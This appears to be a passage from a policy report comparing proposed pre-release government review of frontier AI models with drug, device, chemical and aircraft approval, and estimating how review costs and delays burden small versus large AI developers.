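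In SecureWorld's article, Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell suggests instead that AI laboratories follow the example of the American nuclear industry, which set up an institute to inspect its own plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The laboratories could contribute money and experts to a shared testing body, and the government would provide the legal authority. This would ease the staff shortage faster than federal hiring could, because most people who know how to test frontier models already work for the laboratories. But employees of one company would be examining a rival's unreleased product, and Larkfield might reasonably object if the examiners came from a competitor fifty times its size.

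The simplest division of labor would have private firms run the routine cyber tests and search for safeguard failures, where security clearances matter least. Government testers would check a sample of that work and keep the weapons tests that depend on secret knowledge. CAISI would then need fewer people per model, but still enough experts to notice when a private firm had tested poorly.

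## How does it compare with approving medicines, chemicals and aircraft?

Proposals for government review of frontier AI models resemble the review of new chemicals more closely than the review of medicines. People who want the government to approve these models often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for a system of this kind in October 2026, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). The FDA also reviews medical devices, often under lighter rules, and other agencies review chemicals and aircraft.

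### New medicines

A drug company deals with the FDA at two main points. Before testing a new drug on people, it sends the agency its laboratory and animal results, and it can begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. It then runs trials, usually in three phases, starting with a few volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. If these go well, it applies to sell the drug.

FDA's *Step 4*, a public guide to drug review, says a company seeking approval must submit everything it knows about the drug, from animal studies to the last trial, along with a proposed label. A team of doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists reviews the application, with each specialist covering their own part. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. Once the application is complete, the team has 6 to 10 months to decide. The company has to show that the drug is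 safe and effective for its intended use, so a drug with unclear evidence stays off the market.

The FDA's fiscal 2027 application fee for a drug that needs clinical data is $4,600,753, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. A company that later wants to change an approved drug files a supplement, which has no application fee. Producing the evidence costs far more than the fee: Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put the cost of a single pivotal trial, the kind used to determine whether a drug works, at $30 million to $150 million.

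Writing as FDA officials, Prasad and Makary announced that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the traditional two trials. An ineffective drug passes one trial by luck about 250 times in 10,000, and two trials about 6 times in 10,000. They argue that knowledge of biology now provides much of the assurance a second trial would give, because scientists usually understand how a drug is supposed to work. The agency has since explained the new approach in a draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*.

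### Medical devices

The riskiest devices, such as many implants, need full premarket approval. FDA has 180 days from the filing date to finish its review, according to its *PMA Review Process*, though significant new data can add up to 180 more. An outside panel of experts usually considers the first device of its kind at a public meeting. After approval, the company has to report injuries and malfunctions and submit a supplement for certain later changes.

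Most medical devices take an easier route called a 510(k). The company compares its device with one already on the market, and the FDA clears it if the two are "substantially equivalent", meaning they have the same intended use and any technical differences don't raise new kinds of safety questions. Companies filed 4,151 of these submissions in fiscal 2025, compared with 581 applications for full approval and its main supplements, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

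A 510(k) is officially a notification, but in this report's terms it is a form of approval, because the company can't start selling the device until it receives a letter of clearance, according to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*. The company has to file at least 90 days before selling the device. If it later modifies the device, it has to decide for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety and so needs a new filing. The fee for fiscal 2027 is $28,653, compared with $636,732 for full approval, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

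### New chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is not on the national inventory. The notice describes the chemical's structure, the planned volume and uses, and how workers might come into contact with it. The fee has been $37,000 since 2024.

The company must submit any safety test results it has, but it generally doesn't have to run new tests before filing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. When these data are missing, EPA scientists predict a chemical's hazards from those of similar chemicals.

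Once the company starts production, the EPA adds the chemical to its inventory, and other companies can usually make it without submitting their own notice. The EPA can still require another 90-day notice before anyone puts the chemical to a significant new use.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which safety standards apply, and the agency writes special conditions for features the standards don't cover. The manufacturer then uses calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets the standards and conditions, and it needs the FAA's permission before any test flight.

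A new airliner typically takes five to nine years to certify. The FAA has no deadline, although an airliner application expires after five years unless the manufacturer extends or replaces it. American manufacturers pay no fee. A later version of an aircraft can get an amended certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove again what hasn't changed.

The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf when they confirm that a part or system meets the standards.

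| System | Trigger | Main evidence | Time limit | Fee | Burden of proof | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicine | Sale of a new drug | Clinical trials | 6 to 10 months | $4.6 million | Company shows safety and effectiveness | Supplement |
| Device, full approval | Sale of a high-risk device | Usually clinical studies | 180 days, extendable | $636,732 | Company shows safety and effectiveness | Supplement for certain changes |
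| Device, 510(k) | Sale of a device similar to an existing one | Comparison with that device | Usually 90 days | $28,653 | Company shows equivalence | New filing if safety could change significantly |
| New chemical | First manufacture or import | Existing data and EPA predictions | 90 days, extendable to 180 | $37,000 | EPA assesses the risk; company need not run tests first | Notice for significant new uses |
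| Aircraft | New design | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests | None for the FAA | None | Manufacturer shows it meets the standards | Amended certificate |
| AI review | Planned release of a covered model | Tests by officials and the developer | 30 to 90 days | None announced | On officials in most bills, on the developer under licensing | Largely unsettled |

The times in the table are hard to compare because most of them leave out the work of gathering evidence. A drug company spends years on trials before the FDA's review begins, while officials reviewing an AI model do much of their own testing during the 30 to 90 days. If AI developers had to produce evidence as expensive as one pivotal trial, Larkfield, the imaginary 300-person company with $200 million in revenue, would spend between 15% and 75% of a year's revenue on that evidence.

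### Is there an AI equivalent of a clinical trial?

Suppose 40% of patients recover from an illness without a drug and 50% recover with it. A trial with about 515 patients in each group has a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug does nothing, the trial has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly favoring it. The FDA can know both probabilities before the first patient enrolls because the drug has a defined use and the trial has a measurable outcome.

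A reviewer of a general-purpose model can't calculate either number, because the same model might write tax advice and search for software flaws, and no single outcome covers both. The reviewer could calculate them for one chosen outcome, such as success in taking over a practice network, but would then have to guess how the result carries over to other networks.

Drug regulators also rely on substitutes for the outcomes they care about. Carpenter and Ezell point out in *An FDA for AI* (2024) that in some fields the FDA approves most new drugs on measures such as tumor growth, which can be observed sooner than deaths. Researchers can later check these measures against how long patients live. A practice network is also a substitute, but nobody has data from real AI catastrophes to check it against, and waiting for some would defeat the purpose of reviewing models before release.

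AI review would also differ from drug approval, even with better tests, because some users deliberately try to make models fail. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and future patients will face roughly that risk at most. But attackers search for the rare prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and one who succeeds can post it for everyone else. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore a poor guide to the harm that a few determined ones could do.

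The FAA requires catastrophic aircraft failures to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance interprets as about one per billion flight hours. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, that would mean one such failure every 333 years. Engineers can't test a plane for a billion hours, so they measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how likely several are to fail together. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so reviewers can't do this calculation for it.

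### What the EPA's 90 days show

Like the proposed AI reviews, the review of a chemical notice is short, happens before sale, and requires officials to judge a new product from incomplete evidence. Its history is useful for anyone drafting an AI bill, especially because Congress changed what happens when the 90-day review period runs out.

For the first 40 years of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company could start producing a new chemical after 90 days unless the EPA intervened. The EPA could review the chemical during that time and order the company not to proceed, but it had to justify any restriction, often without the test data it needed to do so. In 2016 Congress turned this into an approval system by requiring the EPA to reach a decision on each new chemical before production could start.

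GAO found in 2023 that the EPA had typically finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10% of the time since 2017. A company whose review is late can get its fee back, but it still has to wait. A $37,000 refund would do little to help Larkfield if it had a finished model and no permission to sell it. The length of the review period in an AI bill matters less than what a developer may do if that period ends without a decision.

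The EPA can also let a company make a limited amount of a chemical, under conditions that protect workers or rivers, until the company supplies better data. An AI agency could similarly let Larkfield serve vetted customers while testing continued. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026.

Such limits might do more good for AI than for chemicals, because a model can reach millions of people on its first day, while a factory takes time to expand. But the limits work only while the developer controls access, so they wouldn't work for open-weight releases.

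### Approving something that keeps changing

A drug molecule stays the same after approval. Carpenter and Ezell note that this lets the FDA combine the experience of thousands of patients who all took the same drug. AI models, however, keep changing after release, so a report of harm from one version might not apply to the next.

If every update needed a new 30-day review and Larkfield updated its model monthly, the company would be under review for 360 days a year. The obvious alternative is to copy the 510(k) and let an update through quickly if it is equivalent to a version officials have already examined.

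The trouble with this is that small changes add up. If each version is 5% more capable than the last and counts as equivalent to it, the tenth update is 63% more capable than the original. Medical devices have had a similar problem. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold an artificial hip that the FDA had cleared by comparison with earlier devices, without a clinical trial. In 2010, DePuy recalled the hip and a related product, which surgeons had implanted in a combined total of about 93,000 patients worldwide. An AI agency could reduce the danger by comparing each update with the last version it had fully tested.

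In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, which helps companies whose software learns or improves. The company can then make those changes without asking again. Larkfield and an AI agency could similarly agree that adding languages or lowering running costs would need no review, while a hacking score above a set level would require one. Agreeing on changes in advance would be harder for general-purpose models than for a device that reads X-rays, because training a model to do one thing better can also improve abilities that nobody was trying to change.

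### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because it doesn't have enough staff. Its acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI agency would face the same shortage and would be strongly tempted to rely on developers' own tests.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of delegation going wrong. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change.

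The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the simulator test, and none of them told the agency.

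The power to stop an unsafe product works only if officials are willing to use it against a large company. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA could have grounded the planes after the first crash. That December, it estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

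Delegation can work. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, flying planes on which the manufacturers had done much of the checking. The feature that failed in the 737 MAX was new, and the people who knew most about it had reasons to keep quiet. Congress responded in December 2020 by restricting delegation for novel and critical features, requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and penalizing companies that interfere with those employees.

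An AI agency could divide the work in the same way, testing new abilities itself and delegating the rest. Developers would also have to report unexpected results and any late change that made a model more powerful. But a frontier model contains far more that is new than an airliner does, so the agency could safely delegate a smaller share of the work.

### Delay, deterrence and harms prevented

Ariel Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, studied three decades of approvals for high-risk medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), she found that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the second, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second. She roughly estimated that the delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting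 the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, Stern also found that the delay makes smaller companies less likely to go first.

An early version of Stern's paper attributes much of the extra time to uncertainty about the procedure, and reports that approval times for later devices fell by about 40% after the FDA clarified what an application should contain. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the extra time. If AI review works the same way, the secrecy of the White House's framework puts companies outside the process at a disadvantage, because they can't prepare for it.

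Delay would also hurt an AI developer more than a device maker. If Larkfield's model earns most of its money in the year before its successor arrives, a 7.2-month delay would use up 60% of that year.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain types of established medical device, more and better new products appeared, especially from smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. A summary from the Cato Institute, which generally favors less regulation, says that deregulation can also improve safety, and that patients and companies may be missing benefits of up to $55 billion a year under the current rules.

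One plausible reason for the safety result is that companies have more to fear from lawsuits when they lack an official approval. Lawsuits would be a weaker deterrent for the worst AI risks, since no developer could pay the damages from a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Rogers also studied devices whose risks doctors already understood. The findings are therefore a good argument for relaxing AI review once a type of model has a track record, but a weaker argument for skipping review of frontier models.

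There is also evidence in favor of required testing. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses differences between American and European medical device rules to estimate how much testing is best. It concludes that without the information from required tests, the risk would shut down the market, because buyers could not tell good devices from bad ones. By its estimate, American policy was close to the best level, while Europe required less testing before sale and could have raised the total benefit by 20% by requiring more.

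Part of this benefit would be missing for AI. A business can try a model for a week and see whether it is useful, which a patient can't do with a heart implant. But that trial doesn't show whether the model would help someone else make a weapon, and most customers wouldn't pay extra to find out. Officials would therefore add most by testing for harm to people other than the buyer, and could let buyers judge whether a model is useful.

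The most famous harm that the FDA prevented involved thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe when an American company applied to sell it in 1960. Under the law at the time, a drug could be sold 60 days after the application unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but doctors abroad discovered this while she waited for better data, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Around 10,000 children in other countries had been born with severe defects. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors for testing.

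In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval for drugs and began to require proof that they worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that these rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little benefit to patients, although others have attributed part of the fall to other causes.

Thalidomide is a mixed precedent for AI. Delaying its approval saved people even though the reviewer didn't know what the danger was, because doctors in other countries were already using the drug and saw the results. An AI company usually releases a model in many countries at once, so a 30-day wait would rarely produce such evidence. A staged release, starting with a small group of customers, could produce some.

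### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Scholars disagree about which part of the AI industry an FDA-style regulator should review. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with 20 experts and compared general-purpose models with the FDA's riskiest class of devices. It found the models at least as complex as those devices and their dangers potentially as severe. It recommended requiring developers to prove a model acceptable before selling it, with a second approval for its use in critical areas. The institute proposed starting with the model mainly because thousands of products may depend on it, so one flaw can spread to all of them.

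The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, thinks the FDA's methods work best on finished applications, where testers can check whether a product does its job safely. It doubts that anyone can list all the possible harms of a base model in advance. The FDA's record offers some support for this view. By May 2024 the agency had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI (*Certified Safe*, 2024), each with a stated medical purpose.

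AI Now's argument is convincing for tools that screen job applicants or read scans, but much less convincing for the dangers that most concern American officials. A criminal who uses a chatbot to attack a hospital is not selling an application that a regulator could review. The only company that could prevent the attack is the one that built or hosts the model.

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell ask what conditions approval needs to work at all. They define approval as required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a product based on the results. The two support each other, because companies test more, and more carefully, when a regulator will use the evidence to decide. Companies that expect to need approval again also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. That reason would be strong for Larkfield, which has a new model every year.

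They then list conditions that medicine meets. The regulator can identify the product and the companies that make it. It can see whether those companies are developing something new and have tested it, and it knows roughly what might go wrong. All of this is easier in an industry with a manageable number of firms.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Relatively few companies train the leading models, and the huge amounts of computing they use are hard to hide. But others can modify a model once they have it, and a thief can use a model that its developer never released, whereas an abandoned drug mostly goes unused. Carpenter and Ezell consider the most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing both the testing and the limits on development and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

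They do not rule out approval. The FDA began in 1906 with power to act only against drugs already on sale, and it gained the power to block new ones in the 1930s. Regulators could start with lighter AI rules, such as reporting and registration, and learn from them how to run a stricter system. *Certified Safe* is more favorable to approval and argues for considering it seriously, but recommends a series of preparations first.

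Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning slowly is risky. The FDA gained powers after disasters that were terrible but limited, and the first AI catastrophe might be worse. Since they wrote, the case for waiting has weakened in cybersecurity, because officials now have tests that clearly separate stronger models from weaker ones, as the British results for Mythos showed. Tests for loss of control are much further behind, so it would make sense for a strict regime to begin with hacking.

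A country with a large market can insist on its own rules for any company that wants to sell there, which makes relocation to countries with weaker rules a smaller obstacle than critics of strict rules often suggest. Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug rules were once looser than American ones but moved toward the stricter standard. That leverage doesn't extend to foreign open-weight models, which Americans can download whether or not the developer wants their business.

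More recent proposals are based on financial regulation. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modeled on FINRA. FINRA is a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for them, examines them and punishes violations under the supervision of a federal agency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea that month. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment.

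An AI regulator modeled on FINRA could pay its testers more than the government does and examine companies and their internal models all year. But the companies would pay for their own supervisor, as Boeing paid the employees who checked its planes.

Financial supervision also takes more people than its supporters tend to mention. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. That is about 2,000 for each technical employee CAISI can afford on its 2026 budget. Still, financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Examiners of AI models would be just as likely to overlook a danger that nobody had imagined.

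### What could carry over to AI

Drug and aircraft regulators get involved when testing itself becomes dangerous, long before anything is for sale. A drug company must wait 30 days before its first human trial, and an aircraft manufacturer needs permission for the first test flight. This early review may be the most useful feature of both systems, but it is mostly missing from the AI debate. An AI version would require developers to tell officials how they will contain a model before letting it attack practice networks, and then to wait briefly for objections. This might have caught the configuration mistake that connected Anthropic's models to the internet in 2026.

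Reviewers' access to the underlying evidence should carry over to AI as well. FDA inspectors can look at original trial records, and reviewers of AI models could likewise demand full logs of a developer's tests, including the failed ones. The FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence when it approves a high-risk device, which is a precedent for publishing summaries of AI reviews.

Approving now and studying later needs more caution. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of studies that companies had promised to do after the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies. An AI agency that approved a model on condition that its developer kept testing it would need a way to restrict the model if the results didn't arrive.

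Fees are one of the easier things to copy. By the estimate in the previous section, enough staff to review 150 models a year would cost about $130 million, or roughly $870,000 per model. That is more than the FDA charges for a high-risk device and less than a fifth of what it charges for a drug. Larkfield would pay 0.4% of its annual revenue, but a company with $2 million in revenue would pay 43% unless the law allowed a waiver like those the FDA gives some small businesses. Fees would also make the agency depend on the industry for its budget, so Congress should set the fee by law and require payment whether or not the model passes.

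## How does the burden change with the size of the developer?

The cost of a review depends mostly on the model and very little on the size of the company that built it. A small company therefore pays a larger share of its revenue for the same review. The cost of delay is an exception. It is higher in absolute terms for a large company, and as a share of revenue it depends mainly on how much the company relies on the new model.

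### What the developer pays for

A developer first has to find out whether a law covers its model, compile a file documenting how it trained and tested the model, and have lawyers check the file. Larkfield, the imaginary 300-person company with $200 million in annual revenue, would need almost as long a file as a company a hundred times its size. A company that releases several models a year could also reuse much of the first file for the others, but Larkfield releases only one.

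Testing adds to a developer's costs even though officials pay for their own tests, because a sensible developer runs similar ones first and repeats them if it has to change the model. The cost depends on what the model can do and how much computing the tests take, so it is about the same for similar models from companies of very different sizes.

Officials also need secure access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits that rely on "deep, secure access to non-public information", and a government review needs much the same. The developer has to provide isolated computers, accounts for the testers, a log of everything they do and rules to protect trade secrets. A large laboratory probably has most of this already, but Larkfield might have to build it, and would then pay more than the large laboratory even in absolute terms.

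The people who can answer the testers' questions are usually engineers who would otherwise be building the next model. Ten such engineers are 3% of Larkfield's staff but 0.2% of the staff at a company with 5,000 employees. If the White House's August framework also denies a developer's own employees access to a model under review, the restriction would hurt Larkfield more than a larger laboratory, which might have other models nearly as good.

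The costs in this table are illustrative and apply to one model.

| Part of the burden | Illustrative cost | How it changes with the developer's size |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and legal work | $300,000 | Nearly fixed; cheaper for a company that submits often |
| Testing and retesting | $1.5 million | Fixed for similar models |
| Secure access for officials | $700,000 | Fixed, or higher for a company that has to build it |
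| Staff time | $500,000 | Nearly fixed |
| Delay | Depends on sales | Grows with revenue from the new model |
| Uncertainty | Hard to price | Usually worse for a company with one product |

The first four items add up to $3 million.

### A formula for the burden

A simple formula combines the fixed costs with the cost of delay:

burden share = (fixed cost + days of delay × revenue lost per day) ÷ annual revenue

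Even if review causes no delay, a fixed cost of $3 million is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $30 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $30 billion.

The formula should count only the days that the review adds. If a 30-day review overlaps with 20 days of the company's own final tests, it adds 10 days. The formula should also count only sales that the developer loses permanently, since a customer who signs the same contract a month later costs the developer little.

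Much of the revenue is probably lost, because frontier models go out of date quickly. Suppose a model would sell well for 180 days before a rival launches a better one. A 45-day review of the model doesn't delay the rival's launch, so the developer loses a quarter of that time.

The next table applies this to four imaginary companies. Each loses a quarter of what its new model would have earned in 180 days.

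| Annual revenue | Share of revenue from the new model | Fixed cost | Lost sales | Burden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Half | $3 million (10%) | $3.75 million (12.5%) | 22.5% |
| $200 million (Larkfield) | Half | $3 million (1.5%) | $25 million (12.5%) | 14% |
| $30 billion | Half | $3 million (0.01%) | $3.75 billion (12.5%) | 12.5% |
| $30 billion | A tenth | $3 million (0.01%) | $750 million (2.5%) | 2.5% |

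A large company that depends on one model suffers almost as much from delay as Larkfield does. Most large companies have other products, though, so the last row probably describes them better than the third.

The delay costs Larkfield about eight times as much as everything else combined, so shortening the wait would help it far more than shortening the form. On these assumptions, the fixed costs exceed the lost sales only for developers with less than about $24 million in revenue.

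The delay might well be shorter than 45 days. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for about two weeks in June 2026 at the government's request, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. A two-week delay would cost Larkfield about $7.8 million in sales and bring its total burden to 5.4% of revenue. But if review became compulsory for many models before the testing agency had enough staff, the wait for testing alone could last longer than 45 days.

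The formula leaves out how easily a company can survive the loss. A large company can pay its staff from other profits or borrow cheaply, while Larkfield might have to cut jobs. TechTarget advises business customers to settle in their contracts who bears the cost if a review runs late, and a large customer could probably make Larkfield bear it.

The formula also works badly for startups with little revenue. If a company has raised $1 billion and sells $5 million a year, a $3 million review costs 60% of its annual revenue but only 0.3% of the money it has raised. Such a company can easily afford the review, so its cash or spending is a better measure of the burden than its sales.

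### Does training already cost far more?

Supporters of regulation often reply that anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can afford to have it reviewed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer about a draft of California's law, puts the cost in the high tens of millions, which it describes as out of reach for early-stage startups. A $3 million review would add 3% to the cost of a $100 million training run.

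*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If the longer-term trend continues, single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A $3 million review would add 0.3% to the cost of a $1 billion run. These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the staff cost, so the review's true share of development costs is smaller.

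The reply is convincing for the fixed costs but less so for delay, because a company that has just spent $100 million on training needs to start earning the money back. Larkfield's $25 million in lost sales would equal a quarter of that training bill.

The reply also weakens over time if the law sets a fixed computing threshold. Frontier runs cost more each year because developers use more computing, but each operation gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by, for illustration, 30% a year, a run that cost $100 million today would cost $34 million in three years and $17 million in five. The same $3 million review would then add 9% and 18% to the cost of the run. Any steady fall in prices would bring smaller companies over the threshold unless lawmakers raised it.

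A lower threshold would have the same effect immediately. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and favor better-funded laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks is a venture capitalist and a prominent opponent of new AI regulation, so he has reasons to stress the cost. The arithmetic partly supports him. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 cost about $10 million, and a $3 million review would add 30% to that. But a law could require much less of models at the lower level, as the European Union does for models below its upper tier.

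The comparison with training costs does not hold for companies that start from someone else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends an existing model's abilities, for example by training it further or adding tools. A company with 20 employees could do this to an open-weight model for well under $1 million, so a $3 million review would cost more than the modification itself. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* considers a narrower rule that would apply to a modified model only if the extra training used more than 15% of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much extra training would cost over $15 million, which few small companies could pay.

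The reply works well for laws that define covered models by training compute, such as California's. It works less well for rules based on what a model can do, such as the June executive order or Senator Warner's 21-day bill, because a cheap model can sometimes do as much as an expensive one.

### Estimates from officials and industry

The closest official American estimate of this burden is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's 2023 order. Companies with models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or with very large computing clusters, would have notified the department every quarter and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. In the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that this would take all the newly covered companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all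 of them "well-resourced". President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

The department had an interest in a low number, because an agency must write an extra analysis if its rule significantly affects many small businesses. It certified that this rule would not. The definition it used limits small businesses to $47 million in annual revenue, so even a heavy burden on Larkfield would not have counted.

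In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. This is the lowest possible figure, since five companies would have needed 1,000 hours each. At about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists use for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $33,500. Rinehart works for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

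The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, whose members would have had to report, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan estimated that reporting would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. This is an outsider's guess, because Wan runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, not a frontier developer. Even the upper figure is only 0.4% of Larkfield's revenue.

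Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work. Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart treats this as a rough check on the official number, but it deserves little weight because the chatbots had no records of actual compliance costs. Agencies often guess, which is a better reason to distrust the official number. In 2018, GAO, the congressional auditor, examined 200 government paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

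Small companies can pay more than large ones for the same task if they have to hire outside help. In California's official assessment of new privacy rules, economists commissioned by the state estimated that a risk assessment on the use of personal data takes 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 if a company's own staff do the work. Rinehart notes that many small businesses would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour, for a total of $17,760. The gap would probably be wider for frontier AI review, since outside experts in that field are scarcer.

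European estimates are higher but harder to apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines how companies might evade the EU's AI Act, cites estimates that complying could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both figures to argue that companies need automated compliance tools. The 17% comes from a 2021 paper, written when the proposed law had no special rules for general-purpose models. A percentage that makes sense for a hospital's scheduling software can't simply be applied to a frontier model. For a $100 million training run, 17% would be $17 million, about 40 times the other estimate.

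Experts also disagreed over what to count. Ben Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, included the quality management system, which can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies that make AI already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Both sides had a stake, since the Commission had proposed the law and Mueller's center belongs to ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules. The Commission's assumption fits an established manufacturer much better than a startup, so an estimate without the system omits a cost that falls mostly on small companies.

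Industry statements about frontier AI rules rarely include numbers. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft of the Great American AI Act could put "entrepreneurs' trade secrets" at risk. Few entrepreneurs would have faced the draft's main rules, which applied only above $500 million in revenue. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objects more specifically to the 2023 order's reporting rule. The rule called for information on who owned and possessed a model, which an open-source project with hundreds of contributors may find hard to provide even if it has plenty of money.

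These estimates cover paperwork and internal changes but not the cost of a delayed launch, which was by far the largest part of Larkfield's burden in the example above.

### How other rules affect small and large companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Like AI review, it makes a company open its internal controls to an outside examiner, and much of the work is the same whatever the company's size. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces GAO figures from the law's early years, when audit fees reached 1.14% of revenue at the smallest listed companies, almost nine times the 0.13% at the largest.

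GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined data from 2019 to 2023 on 96 companies. The law now exempts many smaller companies from having an auditor confirm that their controls work. When a company outgrew the exemption, its audit fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. GAO also cites research suggesting that large companies' more sophisticated controls reduce auditors' work. Good logs and records at an AI laboratory would likely reduce reviewers' work in the same way.

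GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all listed companies. The extra audits may also have improved companies' controls. Among 100 companies that had to correct their accounts, 41 of the 56 exempt ones reported weak controls, compared with 26 of the 44 that weren't exempt. But a gap that size could easily arise by chance in such a small group.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the cost of all regulation together and found a different pattern from that of Sarbanes-Oxley alone. They used federal survey data on employment and pay by occupation at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined these ratings with the survey data to estimate the share of each company's wages that goes to compliance.

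On average, companies spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of their wage bills on regulatory compliance, depending on whether the measure included work on taxes. The share was highest at companies with about 500 employees. In the published version of Trebbi and Zhang's paper, it was about 47% higher at these companies than at the smallest ones and 18% higher than at the largest.

The researchers traced this pattern to two causes. Many rules exempt small companies or ask less of them, so the burden rises as a company grows out of the exemptions. Above about 500 employees, fixed costs matter more, and large companies save money by giving the work to specialists. The researchers found no sign that differences in enforcement played a large role.

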